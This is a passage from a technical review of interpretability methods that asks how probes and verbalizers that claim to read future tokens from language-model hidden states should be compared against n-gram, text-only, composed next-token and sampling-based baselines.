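| Bigram | "New" | 0.35 | 1.5 |
| Trigram | "in New" | 0.55 | 0.9 |
| 4-gram | "located in New" | 0.60 | 0.7 |
| Count of the whole phrase | "Madison Square Garden is located in New" | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Linear probe | state at "in" | 0.40 | 1.3 |
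| Learned prompt | state at "in", then "New" | 0.80 | 0.3 |

The skip tables predict poorly because they average over every possible next word. If "New" follows "in" 0.8% of the time, and "York" follows "in New" 55% of the time, then "York" comes two places after "in" with a probability of 0.008 × 0.55 = 0.0044. Other words between "in" and "York" add almost nothing to this probability.

The linear probe's advantage depends on the baseline. The probe beats the unigram baseline by 11 bits and the skip-bigram by 6.5, but it beats the bigram table that starts from "New" by only 0.2 bits, and the 4-gram table does better than the probe. Accuracy would hide most of these differences on this prompt, because "York" is the top guess of both decoders and every predictor in the table that uses "New", so they all score the same. Accuracy separates them only over many prompts, including ones like "The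 Superdome is located in", where the bigram table still guesses "York" and is wrong.

Longer contexts predict better, but most long phrases never occur in a corpus of ordinary size, and a single occurrence is little evidence of what tends to come next. The usual solution is back-off, which uses the longest context that occurs often enough. If "Garden is located in New" is too rare, the predictor drops words from the left until it reaches "located in New" or "in New". Pal's trigram and 4-gram tables were too large because a table has to store every sequence in advance. Search tools such as infini-gram instead index the corpus, which can contain trillions of tokens, and count any phrase on request.

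Counts of whole phrases would be especially informative for Future Lens, because GPT-J was trained on the Pile, which also supplied the test text. Pal and colleagues describe their work as an extension of research on text that models memorise. In their showcase example, the tool reads "Back to the Future" from a single state after the prompt "Marty McFly from". Web pages must contain that phrase many times. A model could produce the title from the state at "from" because that state already represents the whole title, or because the sequence was common enough in training for the model to continue it one word at a time. Phrase counts from the Pile would at least show how common such cases are in the test set.

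If a probe beats one baseline, the model's state may encode only the statistics used by the next longer one. Language models learn these statistics roughly in order of length, so early in training their predictions resemble word frequencies, then bigram tables, then tables of longer sequences. A probe on a trained model should therefore beat a bigram table even if the model's states encode only the statistics of three- and four-word phrases.

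Which rung is fair depends on what the decoder receives:

| Decoder | Information it has at offset k | Matching count baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on corpus targets | the state at t | skip n-grams that use tokens up to t |
| Linear probe on greedy targets, or where the model's next token is right | the state at t, which in late layers gives away token t+1 | the same, with token t+1 added |
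| Fixed or learned prompt | the state at t and every token from t+1 to t+k−1 | ordinary n-grams that end at t+k−1, with back-off |

On unfiltered corpus targets, a table that starts from the actual next token has information that the state at "in" cannot contain, because the writer may have chosen a word the model did not predict. A probe that loses to such a table may still be doing well. On greedy targets, the next token is the model's top guess, so the late-layer state determines it and the comparison is fair. For the prompt methods at k=2, a fair baseline should use at least the trigram context "in New" and probably earlier words too, since the state can carry them.

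A probe can beat even the best count baseline without any lookahead. A sentence that begins "The home arena of the Knicks stands in" may match no long phrase in any corpus. The baseline then backs off to "stands in" and gives "York" a low probability, although anyone who follows basketball would guess it.

### Ordinary text as a negative control

Ma and Rui, by contrast, used ordinary text to show that probes find little there. They sampled 1,200 sequences from the Pile, 1,000 for training and 200 for validation, and had Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B continue them greedily. They then trained linear probes at every layer of each model to predict the token k places ahead in its own continuation, and compared the probes with a unigram baseline built from all the continuations.

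Top-5 accuracy fell steadily as k grew. At k=8 the probes did no better than the unigram baseline at any layer of the three models, and top-1 accuracy followed the same pattern. Ma and Rui concluded that states which encode a future word in advance "are not a generic property of the residual stream", the running vector that each layer adds to. They used this result as a control for their rhyming couplets, where the rhyme word came about eight tokens after the line break.

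The probes beat the unigram baseline at short range, but that baseline is too weak for this to be evidence of lookahead. A probe that can't beat plain word frequencies won't beat a skip-bigram baseline either, so the tie at k=8 is a real failure of these probes to predict the later word. It is harder to tell whether that failure reflects the states or the probes.

The small training set gives reason to doubt that a probe result near the unigram baseline reflects what the states contain. The validation set has about 21,000 positions in 200 sequences, or 105 per sequence, which suggests roughly 105,000 positions for training. A linear probe has 151,936 × 5,120 weights for Qwen3-32B, or about 780 million, compared with about 1.05 billion for Llama-3.1-70B and 1.4 billion for Gemma-3-27B. That is between 7,000 and 13,000 weights for each training example. If a token never appears as a target,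 training only lowers its score, so in practice the probe can never predict it. With so little data, a probe learns the constants b, which encode word frequencies, more quickly than anything else. An undertrained probe therefore ends up close to the unigram baseline whatever the states contain.

The tie with word frequencies is another sign that the probe is probably not sensitive enough to rule out anything subtler than ordinary predictability. Ordinary text is somewhat predictable eight tokens ahead: lists repeat their format, open brackets in code get closed, and an article about an arena keeps using words related to arenas. A state contains at least its own token and some trace of the topic, so a well-trained probe should do a little better than word frequencies from this predictability alone.

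The confidence bands are also narrower than they should be. Ma and Rui calculate a margin of about half a percentage point from 21,000 positions, but these come from only 200 sequences, and neighbouring positions in a text tend to be similarly easy or hard. The bands also don't account for how much the result would change with a different set of 1,000 training sequences.

The couplet probes also had only 1,000 training examples and still worked well, so a small sample doesn't make every probe fail. But their target was always a rhyme word, which comes from a limited set, while the eighth token of an ordinary continuation can be almost anything. The ordinary-text experiment works as a control for the couplets, because it shows that this kind of probe doesn't produce high accuracy by itself at that distance. The general claim about ordinary text needs more evidence. One way to get it is to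 train on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 sequences and check whether accuracy at k=8 rises. Another is to predict the later hidden state and use the model's own decoder, as Pal and colleagues did. For Qwen3-32B, that would cut the trained weights from 780 million to 26 million, and the decoder would already cover rare tokens.

The linear probes in Future Lens have a milder form of the same problem. With 100,000 training positions, the direct vocabulary probe had to fit 206 million weights and the hidden-state probe about 17 million, so their accuracies of 27.5% and 29.2% probably underestimate what a linear map can read from GPT-J. Bau said in the interview that a full transformer used as a decoder would probably need millions or hundreds of millions of examples, more than they had.

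### Other points of comparison

Baselines longer than a bigram seem to be rare in this literature, and recent studies have mostly used other comparisons. Czinczoll and colleagues trained linear probes to predict later tokens from last-layer hidden states, using models with 1.4 to 1.5 billion parameters and text from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They compared a model trained in the usual way with models also trained to predict their own hidden states at later positions.

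Probes on the specially trained models generally predicted future tokens better, though the models' own next-token predictions tended to get slightly worse. This comparison doesn't depend on which count table is the baseline, because both models read the same held-out text and any table would score the same for both. A difference between the probes must therefore come from the models' states. The result shows that ordinary training leaves some information about later tokens out of the last layer, or leaves it in a form that a linear probe can't read. It doesn't show how much the ordinary model's states add to a count table, which requires conditional probing with the table's forecast as the baseline.

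*Internal Planning in Language Models* addressed the concern about weak probes by using a two-layer network that received the hidden states from every layer and every earlier position at once. The paper's artificial grammar has only 32 tokens, so the probe's output layer is tiny and the shortage of examples per word largely disappears. The paper argues that a linear probe is a special case of this network, so the network's poor results on later tokens set an upper limit for linear probes too. That is true of the best possible network of this kind, but one trained on limited data can do worse than a simpler probe, much as BERT's vectors often did worse than fastText's in the experiments of Pimentel and colleagues. The paper presents the probes as a diagnostic comparison and doesn't use them to validate its main measure.

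## Comparisons with predictors that read only the text

N-gram baselines count exact sequences of words, so a probe can beat all of them just because the language model captures what a text means, as with the sentence about the Knicks' home arena. A stricter test compares the probe with a text-only baseline that also captures meaning.

Researchers can build a text-only predictor by training a probe on an embedding model's vector for the text, as they would on a hidden state. Or they can give the text to a second language model and either ask it for the answer or train a probe on its hidden states.

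A fair comparison gives the probe and the text-only predictor the same text, ending at the same character. *Why2Speak* (2026) used probes to predict whether a model would decide to intervene, and compared them to a classifier that used weighted counts of words in the prompt. Before the model wrote out its reasoning, the probes were only modestly better than the classifier. Afterward they were much better, and the paper infers that the reasoning added information about the decision. But by then the hidden state also reflected the reasoning, and a classifier that used the reasoning too might have done as well.

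Both predictors also need the same training and test texts, the same kind of probe and the same amount of tuning. All positions from one text should be in either the training set or the test set, since a probe could otherwise learn to recognise a particular story. The test of the difference should be paired, which means computing both scores on the same test texts and checking how much the gap varies when those texts are resampled.

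*Confidence Without Cause* (2026), which predicts how sensitive a model is to shortcuts in physics problems, recommends this fitted, paired comparison as the default, and its own results show why. Adding hidden states to a model that combined all the other predictors raised the score from 0.705 to 0.772, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But with 135 families of problems, the 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.001 to +0.137, which includes zero.

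The text baseline also has to be strong, and using an embedding model doesn't guarantee that. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both the most common label and a word-count classifier, which is a low bar. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used word counts, an n-gram classifier and sentence embeddings to predict which capabilities a query requires. On 220 queries with misleading wording, all three scored about 62%, against 79% for probes on Llama 3.1 8B. The wording evidently misled the embeddings as much as the word counts, so beating them is weak evidence that a probe has found more than a competent reader could infer from the text.

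### Predicting the next event in a story

Jung and colleagues made the most careful comparison of this kind for future content. Four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters (OLMo-3.1, Qwen3.5, Gemma-4 and Mistral-Small-3.2) each wrote 500 stories from the prompt "Write a long story". Another language model, gpt-6-sol, marked 23,355 main events in the finished stories, about 12 per story. It labelled each event with one or more kinds of change: within a character, between characters, or in the story's world. Three people checked 30 of the stories, and a majority accepted 92% of the events.

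Linear probes predicted the labels of each later event from the hidden state at the end of the current one. Events were 344 characters apart on average, so even the nearest target was usually dozens of tokens ahead. For each model, 300 stories were used for training, 100 for choosing the layer and other settings, and 100 for testing.

The text baselines received the story up to the same character. Jung and colleagues excluded positions where the last token already contained the start of later text. The embedding model gemini-embedding-2 turned each prefix into a vector of 3,072 numbers in two ways. The full-prefix version embedded the whole prefix at once. The chunk-averaged version split the prefix at the ends of past events, embedded each piece and averaged the results. The same kind of probe then predicted the same labels from these vectors.

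They also tried three supporting baselines: an embedding of the last three sentences, weighted counts of words and word pairs, and a length control that used only the number of sentences and tokens so far. Length can be informative because stories have a typical shape. If conflicts between characters tend to get resolved near the end, a predictor that uses only length will do better than chance.

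The table gives average precision for the next event, averaged over the three labels. For each label, a predictor scores 1 if it ranks every event that has the label above every event that lacks it, and a constant guess scores the label's frequency.

| Predictor | OLMo | Qwen | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | .701 | .643 | .754 | .656 |
| Full-prefix embedding | .572 | .575 | .673 | .575 |
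| Chunk-averaged embedding | .611 | .602 | .660 | .567 |
| Last three sentences | .622 | .609 | .653 | .590 |
| Word counts | .539 | .542 | .608 | .528 |
| Length only | .541 | .520 | .590 | .513 |
| Constant guess | .472 | .430 | .473 | .466 |

The hidden states beat the better of the two main embeddings by .090 for OLMo, .041 for Qwen, and .081 for both Gemma and Mistral. Jung and colleagues counted an advantage as real only if the hidden state beat both embeddings, with a corrected p-value below .05 each time. They used Holm's method to correct across all 120 comparisons, two for each of the 60 combinations of model and distance. All four models met this criterion for the next event.

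None of them passed at any greater distance. The probes significantly beat a constant guess in 27 of the 60 combinations, reaching up to nine events ahead for Gemma and Qwen, but they significantly beat the text-only predictors in only four. At four events ahead, the better embedding scored higher than the hidden state in three of the four models. For Mistral at five events ahead, the embedding led by .057, with an interval that excludes zero. A comparison with the constant guess alone would have suggested that models look many events ahead.

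Most of the success in predicting the next event also came from information that the text baselines could use. The better main embedding accounts for 57% (Mistral) to 81% (Qwen) of the hidden state's gain over a constant guess, and length alone accounts for 25% to 42%.

The hidden states' remaining advantage depends on how good the text baselines are. For three of the four models, the last three sentences gave better predictions than either main embedding, so embedding the whole story must have lost useful detail. The hidden states still beat that baseline, by .034 for Qwen and more for the others. But Jung and colleagues could choose the best of 40 to 64 layers for each model, whereas the embedding model supplied only one vector per passage. Language models are also trained to predict what comes next, so they are more likely than general-purpose embedding models to represent what will happen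 next in a story.

Jung and colleagues write that their comparison "does not establish that the observed text lacks equivalent predictive information", because it covers only the chosen embeddings and linear probes. They leave tests of stronger text predictors to future work.

They also tested whether the direction found by a probe could change the stories. They took the direction in OLMo's hidden state that predicts a next event between characters and added it at every step of writing. With 100 stories per condition, the share of such events rose by 17 percentage points at one strength and 26 at the next. Subtracting the direction lowered the share by 24 and 33 points. A random direction of the same size lowered it by 7 to 8 points, so the effect isn't just from disturbing the model.

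The same procedure failed in Gemma, although Gemma's probes were the most accurate. At high strength, all of its stories became degenerate and contained no events. In OLMo, adding the direction also made the other two kinds of event less common. The intervention acts on the whole story, so it could work by making OLMo write more sociable stories, whether or not the state at the end of one event helps determine the next.

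### Decoders that turn a state into words

Some decoders, called verbalizers, are themselves language models. The researcher inserts a hidden state into the verbalizer and either asks a question about it in plain English or lets the verbalizer continue writing, as Pal and colleagues did with their transplants. If the verbalizer recovers "Madison Square Garden" from the state at "in", it can supply "New York" from facts it learned in training, even if the state does not encode "New York".

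Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested how much this matters. They used the verbalizers Patchscopes, which needs no training, and LIT, which trains a model to answer questions about hidden states. The task, taken from earlier work, covered simple facts in six categories, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. For the input-only baseline, they gave the same language model the original text and the question, with no hidden states.

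The text-only baseline did as well as the verbalizers or better. With Llama-3.1-8B, it answered 64% of the questions correctly, the same as LIT, while Patchscopes answered 38%. With Ministral-8B, the baseline scored 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%. Success on these questions therefore can't show that a verbalizer recovers any information about the model beyond the text the model was reading.

Next they checked whether the states contain enough of the text for a verbalizer to work this way. They trained a separate network on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a model's input from its hidden states at layer 15, then gave the reconstruction and the question to an ordinary Llama model. When the network could use the states at every position, this method also averaged 64% over the six categories. It did better than LIT on one category and worse on two.

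The best reconstruction from the state at only one position, which is what most future-token probes use, averaged about 31%, so even one state can preserve a good deal of a short prompt. Patchscopes scored 38%, but it makes one attempt per layer of the verbalizer, and any correct attempt counts. With a single attempt from the same layer, it scored about 10%.

The third experiment used invented people with made-up attributes, such as a favourite food. Li and colleagues trained a model on their biographies until it learned the facts, then used two verbalization methods to read those facts from its states, with verbalizers that had not been trained on the biographies. Both methods scored zero on all six attributes. Then they reversed the roles, so that the verbalizer had learned the facts and the model under study had not. A faithful verbalizer should have failed, but the two methods gave answers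 that matched the biographies 12% to 50% of the time, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some of these matches may be lucky guesses. Still, the verbalizer must have taken the values from its own memory, since the other model had never seen them.

The input-only baseline for a future-token decoder would be the same decoder, given only the original prefix and asked for the later word. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) suggests a design that makes the source of an answer easier to trace. One network reconstructs text from the model's state without seeing any question, and a separate model answers using only that text. If the reconstruction reads "Madison Square Garden is located in", a reader can see that the answer "New York" needed no information about the model's plans.

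### Properties of a whole response

*Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) makes perhaps the broadest claim about planning, but it has no text-only baseline. Dong, Zhou and colleagues used greedy decoding to generate answers in six tasks from four chat models and their base versions, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They then trained small neural networks to predict a property of the answer from the hidden states at the end of the prompt. They conclude that a model plans at least part of its response as soon as it has read the prompt.

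Their baseline is random guessing, which the probes beat on all the classification tasks. For the two numerical properties, the probes' predictions correlated with the true values, strongly for the chat models and weakly for the base models. But a reader of the prompt could predict something about each property without seeing any hidden state:

| Property of the answer | What the prompt gives away |
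|---|---|
| Length | Whether the question calls for an essay or a short reply |
| Number of steps in a maths solution | How complicated the problem is |
| Animal introduced into a story | The setting and characters in the opening sentence |
| Option chosen in a multiple-choice question | Which option is correct |
| Whether the chosen option is correct | How hard the question is |
| Whether the model judges a statement correctly | How obscure the statement is |

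Dong and colleagues found that probes trained on one set of prompts still worked, though less well, on another, such as a different collection of maths problems. They take this as evidence of planning abilities that transfer, but signs that a problem is difficult would transfer just as well.

Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the actual lengths, and most chat models did only slightly better, while the probes did much better. Dong and colleagues infer that the states contain more about the planned answer than the models can report. The models' own estimates are close to a text-only baseline, since the model reads only the question. But the probes had learned from many examples of actual lengths and the chat models had none, so the gap may reflect a lack of practice at counting tokens.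 A predictor trained on text embeddings of the same examples would have been a fairer comparison.

To get more examples, Dong and colleagues cut answers off several tokens before the key information appeared and used the states at the cut. In one of their multiple-choice examples, the model explains that the person "would go to a populated area" just before it picks the option "populated areas". By then, a reader can tell which option is coming. If the reported scores include these states, some of the accuracy comes from text the model has already written.

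The animal task is the most promising of the six. One prompt opened with a sentence about a big car named Dependable, and a model continued the story with a chatty parrot. Nothing about the car implies a parrot, so a probe that predicts "parrot" before the model writes it may have detected a choice the model made. Or the probe may have learned that this model often puts parrots in stories of this kind, which a predictor using only an embedding of the prompt could also learn. None of the six results separates planning from properties of the prompt.

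### The next paragraph

*ParaScopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) used a longer list of baselines. It tried to recover the next paragraph of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's output from the model's hidden states at a single token, the blank line before that paragraph. One decoder copied these states into an otherwise empty prompt and let the model continue writing. The other used a linear map to turn the states into a vector from which a separate network could write a paragraph.

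They compared each recovered paragraph with the real one by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Having the model continue from the copied states gave 0.43, and the linear map gave 0.55. Their lower baseline, the model writing from an empty prompt, gave 0.20. Adding the first five tokens of the real paragraph to the empty prompt raised the score to 0.50, so they describe the states as worth about five tokens of future text.

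That comparison is misleading as a measure of foresight, because neither the empty prompt nor the five tokens include any of the earlier text, while the states at the blank line are computed from all of it. If an article has been about Mayan architecture for three paragraphs, a decoder that recovers only the topic will write something similar to the fourth. The results fit this explanation. The linear map's paragraphs were at least in a related field 76% of the time, but only 3% matched the real paragraph in moderately detailed content. Continuing from the copied states produced a match at that level of detail 15% of the time, but revealing five tokens did so 17% of the time.

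Pochinkov and colleagues did include a predictor that reads all the earlier text. They had the model itself write the paragraph again from the full context. It reached 0.82 and matched the details 79% of the time, far better than either decoder. They treat this as the ceiling because it shows how reproducible the paragraph is, but it is also a text-only predictor. The comparison lacks an intermediate baseline, an embedding of the preceding paragraphs with the same linear map to the same kind of vector, which would show how much of the 0.55 comes from the topic alone.

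They also tried to recover an outline of the whole answer from the states at the end of the prompt. The recovered outline matched the answer's subject at least moderately in 54% of cases and shared at least basic details with the answer in 24%. The prompts gave a title and the topics to cover, so the subject could be read from the text alone.

A better-controlled experiment used prompts that asked for two paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as blockchain and Mayan architecture, so the topic of the first paragraph gave no clue to the second. With Gemma-2-9B and 20 pairs of topics, text decoded from states just before the blank line had a similarity of only 0.12 to the second paragraph. The similarity rose to 0.48 at the blank line and 0.65 just after it. The prompt names both topics, so a text-only predictor could have named the second one at any point. But the experiment does show when the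 model brings that information into the current state, which seems to be only when it needs it. Pochinkov and colleagues describe the model as relatively short-sighted for this reason.

### Can a good enough reader of the text always match the probe?

Some text-only predictor can always match the probe, because the text determines the hidden state. One such predictor is the model itself. A second copy of GPT-J-6B, given "Madison Square Garden is located in", will write exactly the greedy continuation that the probe is meant to predict. A probe on GPT-J's states can't beat that copy, however far ahead the model has planned. So if the probe loses to a very strong text baseline, that is no evidence against lookahead. There is also little evidence for lookahead if the probe only beats a weak baseline.

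The usual reply is that the state can still show which continuation this particular model is most likely to produce. Suppose one model continues the prompt with "New York" and another with "midtown Manhattan". Both are good answers, so someone who reads only the six-word prompt can't tell which model will give which. Separate probes trained on the two models' states could predict "York" at k=2 for the first model and "Manhattan" for the second.

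This reply works only if the probe's target is the model's own output. If the target is corpus text, the model's preferences matter only as far as they resemble the human writer's. A larger language model reading the same text may well predict what the writer says next better than any probe on the smaller model's states. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that when decoders are trained on web text, predicting what comes next mostly requires knowing the earlier text, and little about what the model is thinking.

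Bauer and colleagues were improving the decoders from *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), which are language models trained to answer questions about hidden states. Part of their training is to predict the tokens before or after a state. When Bauer and colleagues replaced the web text in this part with the model's own reasoning, the decoder's score on their benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.274, on a scale where chance is zero. They call the effect modest, so the choice of target seems to matter less in practice than the argument suggests, at least for this kind of decoder.

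A text predictor can narrow a probe's advantage even when the target is the model's own output. After training on thousands of continuations by one model, it can learn that this model writes "New York" where others write "midtown", and with enough examples it could imitate the model closely. The probe's advantage therefore depends on how much training data the text predictor had.

The strongest evidence that a state can show more than its text comes from cases where several models read the same text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied one verbalizer, without retraining, to three versions of the same model that had each learned to conceal a word. The verbalizer gave a different answer for each version on the same input, which it could not have done by reconstructing the text. Because of their special training, these models differ much more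 in how they continue a story than two ordinary models would. Li and colleagues propose a similar test for ordinary questions, using cases where the verbalizer and the model under study would give different answers to the same input.

A version of this test for future events could use the stories from Jung and colleagues. Qwen could process OLMo's stories up to the same character, and a probe on Qwen's states could predict OLMo's next event, with the layer chosen in the same way. Qwen's states would be a much stronger text baseline than an embedding, because Qwen has also learned to continue stories. If OLMo's states still predicted better, the difference would be specific to OLMo. If Qwen's did equally well, the advantage in the original study probably came from how language models process stories in general.

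Verbalizers are less suited to this comparison than probes. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that a model has an automatic advantage in explaining its own states, because another model represents information differently. Training a separate probe for each model avoids this problem, since each probe learns its own model's representation.

Even if a probe on OLMo's own states predicted later tokens better than a predictor that reads only the text, this would not establish lookahead. The states also encode the model's choice of next token, which may be enough to predict the tokens after it.

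## Comparisons with the model's own next-token distribution

A probe can predict "York" at k=2 from a state that encodes only the next token, "New", so probes are almost guaranteed some success on ordinary text. To show that a state encodes more than the next token, researchers need to know how well the next-token distribution alone predicts later tokens.

### The composed baseline

The composed baseline combines the model's next-token probabilities with a bigram table:

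q(w) = Σ<sub>v</sub> p(v | text) × P(w | v)

Here p(v | text) is the probability the model gives to v as the next token, and P(w | v) is how often w follows v in a corpus. The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and the text affects the result only through p(v | text).

Take the prompt "Our flight lands in", with numbers invented for easy arithmetic:

| Next token | Model's probability | Token after it | Probability in the bigram table | Product |
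|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.6 | York | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Los | 0.3 | Angeles | 0.9 | 0.27 |

If no other next token adds to either total, q(York) = 0.30 and q(Angeles) = 0.27, so the baseline predicts "York". Its only information about the second step is which words tend to follow which. A probe that outputs "York" here may be doing much the same thing.

The 0.27 for "Angeles" is also relevant to a claim in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, which reports that hidden states preserve information about correct answers the model did not give and calls this branch awareness. A state that gives "Los" a probability of 0.3 already contains information about an unused continuation, whether or not the model has computed what follows "Los".

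The formula has to change for greedy targets. If the model gave "New" 0.4 and "Los" 0.35, the products would be 0.20 and 0.315, and the baseline would predict "Angeles". But greedy decoding always picks "New", and "Angeles" is very unlikely to follow it. The matching baseline puts all the weight on the model's top token v\*, so it predicts from P(w | v\*).

For k=3, the researcher applies the table again, to q instead of p. Each application blurs the forecast, and after several it will be close to overall word frequencies whatever the prompt was. The composed baseline therefore gets worse as k grows, as Ma and Rui's probes did, so such a decline is weak evidence about lookahead. At k=8 the composed baseline would probably be only slightly better than the unigram baseline they used, but at k=2 it would be much harder to beat.

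No published future-token study appears to have run the composed baseline. Ma and Rui compared their probes with word frequencies, *Internal Planning in Language Models* with random sampling, and *Predicting vs. Acting* compared probes on two models with each other. Pal and colleagues' bigram table comes closest. It is the greedy version of the composed baseline if it starts from GPT-J's predicted next token, but the paper doesn't make clear whether it does.

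The missing comparison would take little extra compute, since it needs only a bigram table and the next-token probabilities the model already computes at each position. When the target tokens are generated by the model, through greedy decoding or sampling, researchers should count bigrams in the model's own text, because a model may follow "New" with "York" more often than people do.

### From the baseline to the ceiling

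A probe can beat the composed baseline without any lookahead, because the bigram table ignores the rest of the text, such as the name "Superdome". A researcher can make the baseline harder to beat by improving its second step:

| What supplies the second step | What the baseline can use |
|---|---|
| Bigram table | the next-token forecast and common word pairs |
| Trigram table | the same, plus the current word |
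| Smaller language model that reads the text followed by v | the same, plus whatever the smaller model understands of the text |
| The model itself | everything the model would use to write the later token |

With the model itself in the second step, the formula gives the exact probability of each token at k=2 when the model samples its text:

r(w) = Σ<sub>v</sub> p(v | text) × p(w | text, v)

Suppose the model gives "York" a probability of 0.8 after "Our flight lands in New", and "Angeles" 0.95 after "Our flight lands in Los". Then r(York) = 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and r(Angeles) = 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285. A predictor that always answers "York" for this prompt will be right 48% of the time.

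No probe can do better than r on sampled targets, because the state can't contain the result of a later draw. A probe that forecasts f has an average loss of H(r) + KL(r‖f), where H(r) is the entropy of r and KL measures how far f is from r. KL is never negative and is zero only when f equals r, so H(r) is the lowest possible loss. The highest possible accuracy is the largest probability in r.

In this example the composed baseline also predicts "York", so it reaches the same 48% accuracy ceiling as a perfect probe, but their losses differ. When the model writes "York", the composed baseline has a loss of 1.7 bits (−log<sub>2</sub> 0.30), compared with 1.1 bits (−log<sub>2</sub> 0.48) for the exact distribution.

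A single forward run reproduces greedy targets exactly, so the ceiling on probe accuracy is 100%. Forward runs give no such ceiling for corpus targets, because a person chose the words. A probe trained on human text could in principle correct some of the model's mistakes and predict the writer better than the model does.

### Estimating the ceiling

For k=2 a researcher can calculate r almost exactly by running the model once for each likely next token. The number of possible paths grows quickly with k, so longer offsets require sampling:

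1. Take the text up to the probed position and let the model continue it for k tokens, with the same sampling settings that produced the probe's targets.
2. Repeat this S times and count how often each token appears at offset k.
3. Use the shares as an estimate of r, and repeat for every test position.

A share r estimated from S runs has a standard error of √(r(1 − r)/S). For "York" at 0.48, the error is 5 percentage points with 100 runs and 2.5 with 400. *Forking Fast* (2026), which estimates how a model's distribution over final outcomes changes as it writes, also gives an error that shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. Sampling only the first k−1 tokens and averaging the model's full probability distributions for the last one reduces the error by avoiding the noise of the final draw.

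Small samples also make the ceiling look too high. With one run per position, the most common token is the only token, so the estimated ceiling is always 100%. To avoid this, the researcher can pick the most common token from half of the runs and measure its share in the other half. That estimate tends to be slightly too low, because the token picked from the first half is sometimes not the model's most likely one, so the true ceiling should lie between the two estimates.

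The ceiling on a probe's score can change abruptly within a text. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, resampled continuations from individual tokens on seven tasks. They found many "forking tokens", including punctuation marks, where sampling a different token led to a very different outcome. The state just before such a token doesn't determine which way the text will go, so a low probe score there doesn't mean the model failed to prepare.

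Ceilings also differ between models, which may explain why the probes in *Predicting vs. Acting* did better on the assistant model's output than on the base model's. The paper found that the assistant model concentrates its probability on fewer outcomes, which raises the ceiling. It also found that the base model's states predicted the assistant's later tokens better than the assistant's states predicted the base model's, as one would expect if the assistant's text is simply easier to predict. Comparing each probe with its own model's ceiling would show how much of the assistant's advantage remains.

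### What survives into the logits

Instead of a bigram table, a researcher might train a second probe on the model's logits, the scores the final decoder produces before converting them to probabilities. If a probe on a middle layer predicted "York" better than the probe on the logits, the middle layer would seem to contain information beyond the next-token forecast.

Comparing a probe with the model's next-token distribution is flawed if the baseline probe receives all the logits. GPT-J-6B normalises its last-layer state of 4,096 numbers, then applies a linear map to produce 50,400 logits. Because the map has far more outputs than inputs, another linear map can normally recover the normalised state from the logits. A linear probe on all the logits can therefore find almost anything that one on the last layer can, including a plan for later words.

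Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) found in *What do your logits know?* that even a small subset of the logits can contain much more than the next-token forecast. They showed pictures to three models that process both images and text, and asked for a one-word answer on whether each picture contained a certain object. In one set, each picture showed three to ten simple shapes. They chose 2,400 of these pictures, made copies with added noise, and trained linear probes to predict facts about each picture from the model's internal state or its logits at the first word of the answer. They kept all versions of a picture, and all questions about it, in the same data split so that the probes couldn't succeed by recognising a picture they had seen in training.

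The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B. The first two columns give balanced accuracy for the object named in the question. The last gives the average error in counting the other objects, where lower is better. The probes on larger sets used the tokens whose logits reached the highest values in the training data. The number of tokens was a multiple of the number of layers, which is between 33 and 41 in these models.

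| Input to the probe | Colour | Size | Error in counting other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing baseline | 0.12 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Logits of "yes" and "no" | 0.14 | 0.56 | 1.78 |
| As many logits as layers | 0.84 | 0.73 | 1.51 |
| Twice as many | 0.85 | 0.81 | 1.27 |
| Fifteen times as many | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Hidden state at the best layer | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.60 |

A probe on the logits of the two expected answers could predict almost nothing about colour or size. But a probe on as many logits as the model has layers predicted colour almost as well as a probe on the hidden state. The question sometimes mentioned the colour, which would explain part of this. Fedzechkina and colleagues separated the attributes that the question mentioned from those it didn't, and the probes recovered both, though they did better on the mentioned ones. Probes on the larger sets of logits also predicted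 the number of other objects fairly well, even though that number is irrelevant to the answer.

They also simulated a user who sees only the top 20 logits for each question, as some commercial services allow. Colour accuracy then fell to at most 0.48, still well above chance. Results levelled off at about 5,000 questions, though as few as 100 were enough to beat chance.

The study doesn't involve future tokens, but it matters for comparisons with logits. Suppose a middle-layer probe and a logit probe predict "York" equally well. Both might rely on "New", or the logits might carry a trace of the city's full name in the scores of many unlikely tokens. Conditional probing with logits as the baseline has the same problem, because the baseline may already include information from genuine lookahead. A gain over a logit baseline is therefore fairly strong evidence that the state contains more than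 the next-token forecast, but the lack of a gain is only weak evidence that it doesn't. The composed baseline mostly avoids this problem because it weights each token by its probability, so very unlikely tokens contribute almost nothing.

### Adding the state to the forecast

Conditional probing can use the composed forecast q as its baseline and measure how much the hidden state improves on it. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar combined test in the opposite direction in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*. They trained linear probes on the hidden states of six models to distinguish 50,000 ordinary sentences from copies corrupted by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, then tested the probes on examples from linguists' benchmarks. The probes separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the models' own probabilities for those sentences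 did. The probabilities did better on pairs that differed only in how plausible their meaning was.

Wang and colleagues then gave the probe the average log-probability per token as an extra input and found no consistent improvement across models or benchmarks. A separate probe could partly recover that log-probability from the states, explaining 51% to 73% of its variance. The extra input probably didn't help because the states already contained the useful information in the log-probability.

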